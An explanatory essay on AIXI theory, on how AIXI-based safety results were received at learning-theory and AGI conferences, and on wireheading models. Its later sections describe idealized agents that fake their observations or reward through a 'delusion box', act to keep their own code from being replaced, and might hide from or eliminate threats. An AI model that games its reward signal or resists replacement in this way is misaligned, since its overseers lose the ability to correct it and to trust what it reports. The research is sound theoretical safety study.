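# How AIXI-based safety results were received at learning theory and AGI conferences

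## AIXI and why it cannot be computed

AIXI is a mathematical model of an ideal learning agent. Marcus Hutter, a computer scientist at Google DeepMind and the Australian National University, introduced it in 2000 and developed it in detail in a 2005 book. The model combines Ray Solomonoff's 1964 theory of prediction with the aim of reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which a system learns by trial and error to collect as much reward as it can. No computer can run AIXI, but since 2011 researchers have used it to study problems in AI safety: agents that tamper with their own reward signal, rewrite their own code, start from bad prior beliefs, or must predict one another. They published at the Artificial General Intelligence conference (AGI), the Conference on Learning Theory (COLT) and the Conference on Uncertainty in Artificial Intelligence (UAI). Their papers are relevant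 to the claim that only tractable safety theory, meaning theory about systems that a real machine could run, reached respected venues.

### Actions, percepts and value

At each time step t, an agent chooses an action aₜ and its environment returns a percept eₜ, which consists of an observation oₜ and a numerical reward rₜ. The history is the list of all actions and percepts so far. Leike's doctoral thesis, *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (2016), gives a robot as an example. The robot's actions move motors and send data packets, its observations come from cameras and other sensors, and its reward comes from a human supervisor or from a module that checks whether it has reached a goal.

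A policy maps every possible history to an action, or to a probability for each action. An environment maps every history and action to probabilities for the next percept. Most work on reinforcement learning assumes that the latest observation contains everything relevant about the past, but the theory of AIXI does not. Its environments may depend on the whole history, have hidden state, and contain traps that the agent cannot escape.

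Because an endless sum of rewards can be infinite, the theory gives each time step a weight γₜ, the discount, and requires the weights to have a finite total. The most common choice is a constant below 1 raised to the power t. An agent with a finite lifetime of m steps has weight 1 on each of those steps and 0 afterwards. The value of a policy in an environment is then the expected weighted sum of future rewards, divided by the weight that remains:

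V = E[γₜrₜ + γₜ₊₁rₜ₊₁ + …] / (γₜ + γₜ₊₁ + …)

Rewards lie between 0 and 1, so value does too. A policy is optimal in an environment if no other policy has a higher value there after any history. If the agent has finitely many actions and percepts, every environment has at least one optimal policy.

### The universal mixture

An agent that knew its environment would only have to plan. AIXI starts without that knowledge, and its initial belief covers every environment that a program can generate. Leike and Hutter (2015), in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality*, use the term universal prior for any assignment of positive weights w(ν) to all the environments ν in the class, with a total of at most 1. The standard weights are

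w(ν) = 2^(−K(ν)),

where K(ν), the Kolmogorov complexity, is the length in bits of the shortest program that specifies ν. Each extra bit halves the weight, so an environment whose shortest program is ten bits longer than another's starts with about a thousandth of its weight. The universal mixture ξ is the weighted average of all the environments:

ξ(percepts | actions) = Σ w(ν) · ν(percepts | actions)

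AIXI is the policy that is optimal in ξ. It needs no separate learning rule because, under the laws of probability, each percept raises or lowers an environment's weight according to the probability that environment gave it.

Program length depends on the programming language, so the theory fixes a universal Turing machine (UTM), an abstract computer that can run any program, and measures all lengths on it. For pure prediction, the choice of UTM changes the bound on errors only by a constant. AIXI has no such guarantee, and a bad choice can ruin its behavior.

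A class of two environments illustrates the calculation. In environment A, with prior weight 3/4, going left gives a reward of 0.4 and going right gives 0. In environment B, with prior weight 1/4, going left gives 0 and going right gives 1. If the agent has a single step, its expected reward under the mixture is 3/4 × 0.4 = 0.30 for left and 1/4 × 1 = 0.25 for right, so it goes left.

If the agent has two steps, without discounting, the first reward is also evidence. If the agent goes left and receives 0.4, it can rule out environment B, which gave that percept probability zero. Going right first would also reveal the environment. The agent can therefore take the best action for its environment on the second step, for an expected reward of 3/4 × 0.4 + 1/4 × 1 = 0.55. The expected total is 0.30 + 0.55 = 0.85 if it goes left first and 0.25 + 0.55 = 0.80 if it goes right first. An agent that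 could not learn would do best to go left twice, for an expected total of 0.60, so learning is worth 0.25.

If the true environment is B, this agent earns 1 over the two steps, while an agent that knew this would earn 2. AIXI is optimal in the same limited sense. *From AGI to ASI* (2026) states that no other agent achieves a higher expected reward under the universal prior, although AIXI does not achieve the highest reward in every environment.

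### From tractable to beyond the limit

The two-environment problem can be solved by hand in a minute, but the full problem has infinitely many environments. Some are generated by programs that run for an unknown time before they print anything, or that never print anything. This makes the problem uncomputable, but mathematicians distinguish many degrees of uncomputability. Wyeth, Hutter and colleagues (2025) list the ones that matter here in *Limit-Computable Grains of Truth for Arbitrary Computable Extensive-Form (Un)Known Games*.

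A quantity is computable if a program can output it, or approximate it to any requested precision, and then stop. A computable quantity may still be intractable because the program could need longer than the age of the universe. A quantity is lower semicomputable if a program can approach it from below without ever indicating how large the remaining error is. It is limit-computable if a program's estimates eventually converge to it, though they may rise and fall along the way and the program never indicates when they are good enough. For example, whether a given program ever stops is limit-computable, because a procedure can answer "no", run the program, and switch to "yes" if it stops. The final answer is right for every program, but while it is still "no", nobody can tell whether it is final. Above this level, an ordinary computer cannot even approach the answer without a halting oracle,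 an imaginary device that decides whether programs stop.

Leike and Hutter placed AIXI in the arithmetical hierarchy in *On the Computability of AIXI* (UAI 2015). The hierarchy's levels are labeled Δ⁰₁ (computable), Δ⁰₂ (limit-computable), Δ⁰₃, Δ⁰₄ and so on, and each requires a stronger oracle than the one below. The table uses the form of AIXI that correctly maximizes expected reward. In it, ε-optimal means within a fixed small margin ε of the best value.

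| Level | What an ordinary computer can do | What sits there |
|---|---|---|
| Tractable | Finish with realistic time and memory | The two-environment example |
| Computable (Δ⁰₁) | Finish eventually | An ε-optimal policy for a known environment that never ends |
| Lower semicomputable (Σ⁰₁) | Approach the answer from below | The universal mixture ξ |
| Limit-computable (Δ⁰₂) | Settle on the answer without announcing it | ε-optimal AIXI |
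| Beyond | Nothing reliable without a halting oracle | Exact AIXI, with a proven ceiling of Δ⁰₃ |

AIXI is not computable for any choice of UTM. Suppose some program did compute AIXI's policy. Then another program could generate an adversarial environment that simulates the agent, gives a reward of 0 as long as the agent does what the simulation predicts, and gives a reward of 1 forever after the first departure. This environment is computable, so it has some positive prior weight, say 0.01. AIXI provably learns to predict the rewards of the actions it takes. In this environment those rewards are always 0, so AIXI's expected future reward eventually falls below 0.01. But the adversarial environment has kept all its weight because it predicted every percept perfectly, so the expected reward from departing is at least 0.01 × 1. AIXI would therefore depart, which contradicts the assumption that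 the program computes its policy.

AIXI rises from the limit-computable level to Δ⁰₃ because of possible ties between actions. An action's value in the mixture is a quotient of two numbers, each of which a program can approximate from below. The estimated quotient may fluctuate, but it converges, so values are limit-computable. Choosing the best action requires comparing these estimates, which eventually separate if one action is better. If two actions are exactly equal, their estimates can swap order forever, and no finite amount of computation can establish the tie. An agent that accepts any action within ε of the best avoids this problem, so ε-optimal AIXI is limit-computable. Leike and Hutter add that ε may shrink toward zero over time at any computable rate, so the agent loses little by accepting near-optimal actions.

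Another problem with Hutter's 2005 definition of AIXI is that it counts reward only in futures that go on forever. Programs can stop producing output, and the theory treats this possibility as a chance that the environment ends. In an example from Leike and Hutter, one action gives a reward of 1 and then the environment ends, while the other gives a tiny reward and then the environment continues forever with no further reward. The 2005 formula chooses the tiny reward. It also raises the upper bound for exact AIXI with an infinite horizon to Δ⁰₄, and under it even the ε-optimal version is not limit computable for some UTMs. Leike and Hutter replaced the 2005 formula with a recursive one that counts all the reward the agent receives, and the table uses that version.

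Leike and Hutter state without qualification in their abstract that AIXI is not limit-computable, but their theorems are narrower. The lower bound that rules out limit computation applies to the 2005 formula with an infinite horizon, and to universal Turing machines they built for the purpose. For the exact agent under the recursive formula, they proved an upper bound of Δ⁰₃ and showed that the agent is not computable, which leaves a gap between the upper and lower bounds. *Formalizing Embeddedness Failures in Universal Artificial Intelligence* (2025) is more careful, saying that AIXI without the ε tolerance "may be as hard as" Δ⁰₃.

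The limit-computable version of AIXI amounts to a program that someone could start, interrupt at a deadline and read off its current best action, with no way of knowing how good that action is. Leike describes this procedure in his thesis and says that it is not practically feasible.

### Why theorists study an agent nobody can build

Ring and Orseau, in *Delusion, Survival, and Intelligent Agents*, a paper from the 2011 AGI conference, justified their use of incomputable agents in a footnote: "Only incomputable agents can be guaranteed to find the optimal strategy." They considered this guarantee useful for discussing the theoretical limits of computable agents. No computable agent can have it, because for any computable policy there is a computable adversarial environment that gives no reward while the agent follows the policy and full reward once it departs. However, AIXI's own guarantee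 is weaker than the footnote suggests. Orseau had already shown in 2010 that AIXI is not asymptotically optimal in the class of all computable environments: in some of them, its value never approaches the best achievable value, however long it runs. AIXI is still guaranteed to be optimal on average across environments, weighted by its prior.

Leike argues more broadly that unlimited computation trivializes chess and Go, because exhaustive search solves them, but not the problem of acting in an unknown world, where the agent still has to decide when to exploit what it knows and when to risk exploring. Setting computation aside therefore separates difficulties that faster hardware would remove from those it would not. This also makes AIXI attractive for work on safety. If an agent with perfect inference and unlimited planning would still seize control of its own reward signal, a shortage of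 computing power cannot explain the failure. Desirable properties carry over less reliably, since any approximation of the ideal agent may lack them.

Leike treats AIXI as a descriptive model, an abstraction from whatever a future strong AI turns out to be, and warns against reading it as a plan for building one. *On the Computability of Solomonoff Induction and Knowledge-Seeking* (2015) similarly describes the aim of such models as answering how to solve reinforcement learning "in theory". Leike and Hutter still required any ideal of a perfect agent to be limit-computable, arguing that a model no ordinary machine can approximate would be useless as a guide to practical research. This requirement is far weaker than tractability, but exact AIXI under its original definition fails it.

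People have built programs that approximate AIXI. The textbook *An Introduction to Universal Artificial Intelligence* (Hutter, Quarel and Catt, 2024) calls AIXI the theoretical gold standard for intelligent behavior and teaches approximations that replace the universal mixture with an efficient method of Bayesian prediction, and full planning with random sampling of possible futures. Leike judged in 2016 that systems based on neural networks easily outperformed such approximations. He also pointed out that AIXItl, Hutter's version with limits on running time and program length, does not converge to AIXI as the limits grow, although people often cite it as a computable approximation.

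### An agent outside its own class of environments

AIXI assigns weight only to computable environments but is not itself computable. Leike observes that this asymmetry places AIXI computationally above its environment and prevents the environment from containing other AIXIs. If two AIXIs share a world, each is part of the other's environment, so neither assigns any weight to its true environment. The theorems about what AIXI learns then no longer apply, because they assume that the true environment is among those given weight.

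*AIXIjs* (2017), which describes a software demonstration of AIXI-style agents, notes that for technical reasons the literature typically uses the lower semicomputable environments, a slightly larger class than the computable ones. This does not solve the problem, because Leike and Hutter prove that any lower semicomputable policy with finitely many actions is already computable. Since AIXI is not computable, it is not lower semicomputable either.

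AIXI also does not model itself as part of its environment. The formalism is dualistic, meaning that the agent is separate from its environment and interacts with it only through actions and percepts. Leike considers this accurate for a chess program but often false for a robot, whose processor is part of its environment. Ring and Orseau called the assumption that agents exist "outside" their environment strong and unrealistic. *Embedded Agency* (2019), by Abram Demski and Scott Garrabrant, describes what changes without this assumption. An agent contained in its environment is smaller than the environment, so it cannot store an accurate, detailed model of it. The agent can also alter itself, and some threats to it come from within.

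Theorists who wanted to study agents that rewrite their own code, or that reason about other agents like themselves, therefore had to change the model before they could state a theorem. One way is to enlarge the class of environments with a reflective oracle, a randomized device that answers questions about programs that can themselves consult it. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (Meulemans, Nasser and colleagues, 2025) builds on this construction because it allows environments that contain other AIXI agents. The resulting agent is still uncomputable, but it has the same level of computability as the environments it considers.

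## The claim that only tractable safety theory reached respected venues

The tractability claim is that respected venues accepted theoretical work on AI safety only when it was tractable. It suggests that conferences would have rejected safety research built on AIXI, because no machine could run exact AIXI. Nobody appears to have published the claim in exactly this form. The closest statements come from a 2016 dispute over the research of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit in California, and they concern the quality and usefulness of that research, not conference decisions.

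### The nearest published statements

MIRI began in 2000 as the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence and turned to technical research in 2013. Its main program, "highly reliable agent design", looked for mathematical accounts of how an advanced AI system should reason and make decisions. *Arguments about Highly Reliable Agent Designs as a Useful Path* (Rice and Manheim, 2022) calls it one of the most controversial and ambitious approaches to AI safety.

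In 2016 the grantmaker Open Philanthropy evaluated the program before deciding how much to give MIRI. It examined five results that MIRI considered noteworthy, with help from four technical advisors and eight outside reviewers, seven of them computer science professors. Daniel Dewey, a program officer at Open Philanthropy, spent about 100 hours trying to understand the research agenda. The reviewers found most of the work "technically nontrivial, but unimpressive". Open Philanthropy compared the total output to what an intelligent but unsupervised graduate student might produce in one to three years, and it recommended a grant of $500,000 instead of the $1.5 million a year it had considered.

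Some of Open Philanthropy's criticisms resemble the tractability claim. It objected that MIRI had little contact with mainstream academia and very little hands-on experience with machine learning. Open Philanthropy's advisors largely agreed that MIRI's program was especially unlikely to help if deep learning produced transformative AI within 20 years. They disagreed about the program's value, and the most optimistic, Paul Christiano, had thought about such questions the longest. But Open Philanthropy made no claim about what conferences accept, and one of the five results had already appeared in the proceedings of a 2015 conference on theorem proving.

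In *Comments on the Open Philanthropy Project’s Anonymized Reviews*, Soares (2016), MIRI's executive director, answered the published reviews point by point. He wrote that MIRI was "not looking for practical algorithms" and that it started from ideal models such as Solomonoff induction, the uncomputable theory of prediction behind AIXI, and worked from there. He added that a nonprofit was a sensible home for these problems partly because they are "often an awkward fit for academia". That is about as close as anyone in the dispute came to the tractability claim, and it came from a defender of the research. It is still a weaker claim, because Soares meant that the problems do not suit the established methods and subfields of computer science, and his references include a UAI 2016 paper on uncomputable agents.

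### Three readings of the claim

The word "only" can be read in three ways. The universal reading is that no respected venue accepted any safety theory about an uncomputable agent, and one counterexample would refute it. Read literally, "only tractable" would also be refuted by a paper whose algorithm is computable but far too slow to use. Requiring an uncomputable agent makes a counterexample harder to find, but it avoids an argument about how slow an algorithm must be to count as intractable.

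The proportional reading is that most of the safety theory that venues accepted was tractable, so several counterexamples would not necessarily refute it. Assistance games and causal incentive analysis, the usual examples of tractable safety theory that mainstream AI conferences accepted, make this reading plausible. Assistance games model a machine that has to help a person without knowing exactly what the person wants. Causal incentive analysis uses cause-and-effect diagrams to work out which variables an agent would gain by observing or controlling. Researchers can work through small examples of both on an ordinary computer. But these successes don't show how often less tractable theory was accepted, so testing the proportional reading requires a count.

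Such a count would depend heavily on what it included. According to MIRI's record of the versions of its papers, *The Value Learning Problem* began as a technical report in January 2015, reached an ethics workshop at a large AI conference in 2016, and appeared again in a 2018 book. Whether it "reached a respected venue" depends on whether a workshop counts. A report by Scott Garrabrant and colleagues on uncertainty about mathematical statements became a paper at the 2016 AGI conference. For another report from January 2015, on realistic world models, the record lists a later edit but no conference. The record also doesn't include where papers were first submitted, so nobody can calculate a rejection rate from it.

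Even a complete count of accepted papers could mislead without a count of submissions. If authors submitted 100 tractable papers and 10 about uncomputable agents, and conferences accepted 30% of each kind, tractable papers would make up 30 of the 33 accepted, or 91%, even though reviewers treated both kinds alike. Something similar may have happened with MIRI's research. Soares explains that MIRI chose questions that do not fit existing methods because it expected to make more difference where few others were working. An organization with that policy will probably produce few papers that suit an established conference, whatever reviewers think about computability.

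The stronger, causal reading is that papers were accepted because their theory was tractable. If so, reviewers would have rejected some papers because no machine could run the systems in them, and accepted similar papers about more practical systems. Neither a single counterexample nor a count of papers can settle this. The best evidence would be conference reviews, especially those of rejected papers, which conferences usually keep confidential. The reviews from the 2016 grant evaluation are a partial substitute, since they record what qualified readers disliked about highly idealized theory.

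### What expert reviewers objected to

Open Philanthropy's *Anonymized Reviews of Three Recent Papers from MIRI's Agent Foundations Research Agenda* (2016) covers three papers, none of them about AIXI. Two drew explicit complaints about computation. *Inductive Coherence* gives a procedure for assigning probabilities to mathematical statements that nobody has yet proved or refuted. Given a statement and a number n, it returns an estimate that converges as n grows. An external reviewer pointed out that its running time is double-exponential in n. If that meant 2^(2ⁿ) steps, for example, n = 10 would require a 309-digit number of steps. The reviewer also suspected that no program could decide how far an estimate still was from its final value, a weakness that limit-computable agents share.

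The other paper, *Asymptotic Convergence in Online Learning with Unbounded Delays*, concerns a forecaster that learns the outcome of each prediction only after a delay, and the delays can grow without limit. This models predicting the results of longer and longer computations. In general, no forecaster can keep up with the best available expert. If the outcome of prediction n arrives after a delay of about eⁿ steps, only about log T outcomes have arrived by time T, too few to identify the best expert. The paper therefore proves a weaker result, that the forecaster eventually matches an ideal expert if the available experts include one. One external reviewer complained that the paper considered only whether the algorithm finishes, not its efficiency. Another found it "rather intriguing if not self-defeating" to assume unlimited computing power when the question arises from a shortage of it.

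Soares replied to the complaint about running time that "doubly exponential" mainly meant "computable" in this context, and that this was progress because the existing ideal theories were uncomputable. The reviewers were comparing the algorithm with working software and objected that it would never finish in practice, while Soares was comparing it with Solomonoff induction, which can't be computed even in principle.

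A theory of limited reasoning can fairly be criticized for assuming unlimited computation. That criticism does not apply as easily to AIXI, because a shortage of computing power is not what would lead an agent to tamper with its own reward signal. A reviewer could dislike *Inductive Coherence* for its running time and still accept a theorem about an uncomputable agent.

Reviewers also raised several objections unrelated to computation. The reviewer who raised the double-exponential running time had first asked why the properties in *Inductive Coherence* were the right ones to want, and saw no obvious way to include prior beliefs. One external reviewer of the paper on delays found gaps in the main proof and missing references to earlier research. Another thought a competent graduate student could derive the main results in a day or two. Soares agreed that the proof had been "a bit lax", said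 a co-author had posted clarifications, and admitted that the notation was more unusual than necessary because the authors were not from the subfield. Any of these faults could lead a conference to reject a paper, so a rejection would not have shown that intractability was the reason.

The third paper, *Proof-Producing Reflection for HOL*, by Benja Fallenstein and Ramana Kumar, received the warmest external review. HOL is a logic in which a computer can check proofs, and the paper shows how software can reason in HOL about HOL's own proofs. One use would be a program that installs a new version of itself only after checking a proof that the new version is acceptable. Gödel's theorems prevent a consistent system of this strength from proving its own consistency, so the method justifies trust in each layer of checking by assuming another very large infinite set. Fallenstein and Kumar also built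 a working prototype. The external reviewer called the paper an important milestone and estimated that about 20 people in the world had the background to start such a project immediately.

The only one of the three papers with working software therefore did best, as the causal reading would predict. But the reviewer also praised its novelty, its clear writing and the rare combination of skills behind it, and criticized it for lacking a case study. Three papers are too few to separate these explanations. Forecasts that Soares made before the reviews count against the causal reading. The table gives his estimates of the chance that outside reviewers would judge a result good, next to what the reviewers wrote.

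| Result | Computation | Forecast of a "good" verdict | Outside reviewers' opinion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reflection in HOL | Working prototype | 10% | Novel and very well written |
| Inductive coherence | Computable in double-exponential time | 20% | Apparently correct, but slow and poorly motivated |
| Learning with unbounded delays | Computable, efficiency ignored | 8% | Adds little; gaps in the proof |
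| Solution to the grain-of-truth problem | Uncomputable | 40% or more | Outside the review |

Soares gave his highest forecast to the paper that went to UAI in 2016, the only result in the table about uncomputable agents, so he evidently did not expect uncomputability to put reviewers off. His forecasts were not reliable, as the low figure for the HOL paper shows, but he had already seen reviews of MIRI's research from the International Joint Conference on Artificial Intelligence (IJCAI). He expected reviewers to say again that the paper was well written and the mathematics correct, but that it was unclear whether the mathematics was hard, what problem it solved or what applications it had. Of these complaints, only the one about missing applications might partly be about intractability.

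Eliezer Yudkowsky, a senior researcher at MIRI, had described another obstacle in an email that Soares reprints. He expected the techniques that eventually make AI safe to have very simple cores. He thought these would seem easy to invent to a reviewer who had not struggled with the problem. If he was right, reviewers who reward difficult proofs would undervalue some useful safety research, whether or not it was tractable.

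The kind of guarantee the reviewers preferred may matter more than computability. One reviewer compared *Inductive Coherence* with research from the 1960s on learners that settle on the right language "in the limit" without ever knowing that they have done so. According to the reviews that Open Philanthropy published, that approach had largely given way to a weaker model, probably approximately correct learning, which requires only that a learner be nearly right with high probability and lets theorists calculate how much data is enough. A reviewer used to such bounds could object to any theorem that guarantees success only eventually, even one about a fast algorithm, but would have no reason to object to a theorem showing that an ideal agent fails.

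All of this evidence is indirect, because the reviewers were advising a funder rather than deciding whether to accept a paper. The funder, Open Philanthropy, asked them in a questionnaire how hard the results would be for others to derive and how significant they were. It did not treat its assessment as final. In *Machine Intelligence Research Institute General Support 2017* (2017), it announced a larger grant of $3.75 million over three years and recalled that the technical quality of MIRI's research had been difficult to evaluate. The reviews show that some experts hold impractical computation against a paper, but not that conferences rejected papers for it.

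### Four tests for a counterexample

The claim is easiest to check when read as allowing no exceptions, provided that the standard for a counterexample is set in advance. A counterexample must be a safety theory result about an uncomputable agent that a respected venue accepted for its safety content.

An agent that is computable but takes a lot of computation to run does not pass the test of uncomputability. *Inductive Coherence* would fail because its procedure always finishes, while an agent that is limit-computable but not computable would pass. A paper that proves one theorem about a practical learning algorithm and another about an ideal agent is harder to judge, because the reviewers may have accepted it for the practical theorem. Such a paper is a convincing counterexample only if the theorem about the ideal agent is a main result, not a closing remark.

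A paper counts as safety theory here if the text that reviewers read describes a way in which an agent could defeat its designers' intentions, or a condition that would prevent this. The paper need not use the word "safety", which was less common in 2011 than it later became. Later interest from safety researchers is not enough. Suppose a paper proves that agents that behave terribly satisfy a standard definition of optimality, and presents this as a problem for the definition. Safety researchers may find the theorem useful years later, but the reviewers who accepted it were judging a paper on optimality. Private motives are not enough either. MIRI worked on reflection in HOL because of its concerns about AI, yet Soares recalled that the paper left out the AI motivation entirely, and one of the funder's advisors found only brief allusions to safety.

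"Respected" is the vaguest word in the claim, but COLT and UAI are both established, peer-reviewed conferences, and neither depends on researchers who study AIXI. COLT specializes in the mathematics of machine learning, and its papers consist mainly of definitions and proofs. Much of the research in that field is about how much data a learner needs, without regard to computing time, so a theorem about an agent with unlimited computation is less unusual there than it would be at a conference on applications. UAI, which held its 32nd meeting in 2016, covers reasoning and decision-making with incomplete information, much of it based on probability.

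It is hard to say whether the AGI conference counts as a respected venue. It was only in its ninth year in 2016, and it exists for research on general intelligence, a subject for which AIXI is one of the standard formal models. Springer publishes its proceedings in the series *Lecture Notes in Artificial Intelligence*, and Soares notes that a MIRI paper of 2014 went through peer review there. But the editors of the 2014 proceedings included Laurent Orseau, who had himself written about the safety of uncomputable agents at the 2011 meeting. Such overlap is normal in a small field and is no sign of favoritism, but it means a skeptic could acknowledge every AIXI paper at the AGI conference and still maintain that the wider field was uninterested. The skeptic could not dismiss a paper at COLT or UAI this way without refusing to count any venue that accepts uncomputable theory as respected, which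 would make the claim true by definition.

A conference's low acceptance rate does not show what its reviewers value. The reason a respected venue accepted a paper is hardest to infer when the paper's theorem interests two audiences. A paper might solve an old problem in game theory, use uncomputable agents to do so, and mention in its introduction that advanced AI systems will have to reason about one another. Its acceptance proves that the venue publishes uncomputable theory, but not that the reviewers cared about the sentence on AI. Without the reviews, the best available evidence is the paper's emphasis. If the title, abstract and main theorem all concern a safety problem, the reviewers almost certainly considered that problem a legitimate subject. They may have ignored safety if the paper mentions it only as motivation.

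## Wireheading: agents that control their own inputs

Wireheading means gaining reward by subverting the reward, or the evidence about it, instead of doing the intended task. The name comes from rats that neglected their food to press a bar that sent current through a wire into the reward center of their brains. Eliezer Yudkowsky had argued informally that AIXI would find ways to control its reward channel. Ring and Orseau presented a formal model of a similar idea at the 2011 AGI conference. In their first, mild example, a robot rewarded for moving forward and avoiding obstacles soon discovers it can do both by turning in circles. A more capable agent might reprogram the hardware that issues its reward.

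### The delusion box

Ring and Orseau divide the agent's world into an inner environment and a delusion box, which sits between the inner environment and the agent. Each action has two parts, an ordinary action for the inner environment and a program for the box. The program defines a function d from observations to observations. The inner environment responds to the ordinary action with an observation oᵉ, the box applies d to it, and the agent receives o = d(oᵉ). At first, d leaves every observation unchanged. The agent does not know in advance that its actions have two parts, so it has to discover the box. P(DB) is the probability it currently assigns to worlds that contain one.

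The paper compares four agents, none of which has to be computable. Each plans as AIXI does, by maximizing expected value under a prior over computable environments. They differ only in what they value and how they weight future steps.

| Agent | What it values | What it does with the box |
|---|---|---|
| Reward-seeking | The reward in each observation, over the next m steps | Sets its reward to 1 permanently |
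| Goal-seeking | Observations showing that it has reached its goal, worth half as much for each step of delay | Fakes those observations if that is quicker |
| Prediction-seeking | Each correct prediction of its next observation, over the next m steps | Feeds itself a predictable sequence |
| Knowledge-seeking | Having ruled out as many environments as possible m steps from now | Does not use it consistently |

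The reward-seeking agent includes AIXI as a special case. Let p stand for P(DB), and let r̄ be the average reward the agent expects if the box exists but it leaves the box alone. If it programs the box to show a reward of 1, it receives 1 if the box exists and at least 0 if it doesn't, so this choice is worth at least p. For the alternative, Ring and Orseau generously assume that the agent would earn the maximum reward of 1 in a world without a box. Leaving the box alone is then worth at most

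p · r̄ + (1 − p) · 1 = 1 − p(1 − r̄).

The agent will therefore use the box once p > 1 − p(1 − r̄), which rearranges to

P(DB) > 1/(2 − r̄).

If the agent expects no reward without the box (r̄ = 0), the threshold is 0.50. It rises to 0.67 for r̄ = 0.5 and 0.91 for r̄ = 0.9. An agent that already expects high reward has less to gain from the box, so it needs to be surer that the box exists.

The formula gives the latest point at which the agent switches, but the agent may switch earlier. Suppose honest work earns r̄ whether or not the box exists, and a failed attempt to use the box earns nothing. The agent then switches as soon as p exceeds r̄. For r̄ = 0.5, this threshold is 0.50, compared with 0.67 from the formula. High rewards postpone the switch but don't rule it out, because the threshold is below 1 whenever r̄ is. The argument assumes, however, that exploration has made P(DB) high enough.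 Orseau had shown the year before that AIXI can stop exploring too early, in which case it may never find the box and so never use it.

The goal-seeking agent often needs much less evidence. If it could fake success with three observations but would need ten actions to succeed honestly, the delay makes fake success worth 2⁻³ and honest success worth 2⁻¹⁰. It will therefore use the box once P(DB) exceeds 2⁻⁷, or about 0.8%. The prediction-seeking agent uses the box because it can predict a sequence it has programmed itself without error, but may still make errors when predicting the inner environment.

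Ring and Orseau compare the reward-seeker to a drug user, except that it keeps its ability to reason. It can falsify the reward and leave the rest of each observation intact, so it still receives accurate information about its environment. The goal-seeker and the prediction-seeker have to replace their observations entirely, so they lose that information.

The knowledge-seeking agent has the opposite preference from the prediction-seeking agent. It wants its history to be as improbable as possible under its prior, because an improbable history rules out many environments. The agent gains little from the box because it wrote the program that produces the output. While the box hides the inner environment, the agent can at best confirm that it lives in one of the many worlds with a box, and it has to look at the inner environment to find out which one. The agent may still try the box occasionally.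 The claim is only that it will not use the box consistently.

### From reward-seeking to survival

An agent with a delusion box and a permanent reward of 1 has nothing more to gain, provided that nothing can interrupt it. The second half of the 2011 paper drops this assumption. It places the agent's code in the inner environment, which can read and rewrite it, and an infinitely fast computer outside the world runs whatever code is there. For comparison, Ring and Orseau define a survival agent, whose utility is 1 at each step where its original code is intact and 0 otherwise.

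One simple case has only two possible programs, the reward-seeking agent and a "simpleton" that repeats a single action and makes the box show a reward of 0. While the reward-seeker's code is intact, it can set its reward to 1. Once the simpleton replaces it, the reward is 0. The agent therefore receives full reward exactly when its code is intact, which is also how the survival agent's utility is defined. The reward-seeker and the survival agent look equally far ahead, so their best policies are the same. The reward-seeker therefore acts only to preserve itself, whatever task its designers had in mind.

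This result depends on the simpleton not keeping the reward at 1. The original agent values its code only because the code keeps the box running, so if the simpleton also kept the reward at 1, the agent would have no reason to resist being replaced.

The goal-seeking agent is harder to predict. It might look for a safe place in the inner environment and use the box there. Ring and Orseau suggest that it could make itself safe by hiding, eliminating threats or negotiating. It may do honest work instead if that is safer. The prediction-seeker faces a dilemma, because watching for danger exposes it to observations that it might fail to predict. The knowledge-seeker also protects its code, which it needs to choose informative actions. It does not become a mere survival agent, because it learns nothing just by keeping its code intact.

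The goal of survival can also discourage learning. In one of the paper's examples, an environment deletes the survival agent's code for one step whenever the agent takes a certain action. Once the agent considers this environment likely enough, it never takes the action again, so it would never find out if the real environment stopped deleting its code after the last attempt.

Ring and Orseau call their results "statements" supported by "arguments", not theorems with proofs, although they say that they give proofs where possible. The distinction matters less for the reward-seeker's threshold, which is a short and nearly complete calculation once the agent has learned enough about the box. The survival result covers an agent that already knows its environment and can only be replaced by the simpleton. Ring and Orseau find it "reasonable to assume" that a learning agent would behave similarly.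 Their claim about the knowledge-seeker also covers only an agent that knows its environment, though they expect it to extend to a learning one. The paper gives convincing reasons for self-delusion but does not establish how widely they apply. COLT reviewers would probably have asked for more, so we cannot infer from the paper's acceptance at the AGI conference how COLT would have received the idea.

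The paper studies intelligent agents that can alter their inputs and code, and concludes that a knowledge-seeking agent may be best suited for artificial general intelligence. It does not name safety as its aim, but its main example, an agent that finds shortcuts "not desired by its designers", meets the test for safety content set out earlier. Its recommendation would not satisfy many safety researchers, because although a knowledge-seeker behaves as designed, nothing in its design makes it useful to people or stops it from harming them if that would be informative.

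### Utility functions over a learned model

Bill Hibbard, a researcher at the University of Wisconsin–Madison, proposed a remedy that does not require giving up on human goals. In *Model-based Utility Functions* (2012), he observed that the deluded agents calculate utility directly from their observations. He suggested that an agent should first infer a model of its environment from its history of actions and observations, and then calculate utility from the state of that model. He compared this to his concern for his dogs. He could not see or hear them, but he believed they were resting in the kitchen and judged them reasonably happy. He had a reason to avoid faked observations because they would make his model of the dogs less accurate.

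He worked out two small examples. In the first, three switches change according to fixed rules, except that one takes the opposite value 1% of the time. The agent observes two switches and receives utility for matching the third, which it never sees. It can also overwrite its observations, which gives it a simple delusion box. Overwriting them would make it lose track of the two visible switches and guess the third less accurately, so it doesn't use the box.

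In the second example, the agent can see a switch that keeps its value for four steps and then takes a new random one. The agent has to predict the next value. It is certain of three predictions out of four and has to guess the other, so its average utility is 0.75 + 0.25 × 0.5 = 0.875. If it keeps the box on, it has to guess every time and averages 0.5.

Hibbard described his demonstration as "by examples rather than a proof" for a broad class of agents. His general reason is that utility depends on accurate estimates of the environment, which require undistorted observations. He noted an exception for environments without randomness, where an agent with a perfect model can predict everything without observing, so it has no reason to avoid the box or to prefer it.

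The remedy also requires the designer to know something about the world. The agent learns its model only after it starts running, so the designer has to write the goal as a description, such as "1 when John Smith is healthy, and 0 otherwise", and rely on the agent to match that description to something in the model. If nothing matches, the agent fails or keeps searching. Hibbard therefore claimed only that the method should work for agents designed to act in the physical world, not in arbitrary environments.

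Matching a goal to the wrong part of an agent's model may be worse than finding no match. In his short note *Wireheading, the Delusion Box and Model-Based Utility Functions* (2013), Hibbard acknowledged that the method requires an accurate model, but replied that an agent with a bad model would have much simpler problems than wireheading. For example, someone who mistakes a pistol for a hair dryer may shoot himself while drying his hair. This is a fair answer for gross errors, but it is less convincing for a model that predicts almost everything correctly and still identifies "John Smith is healthy" with an entry in a hospital's database. An agent with such a model could seem competent for years and then edit the database.

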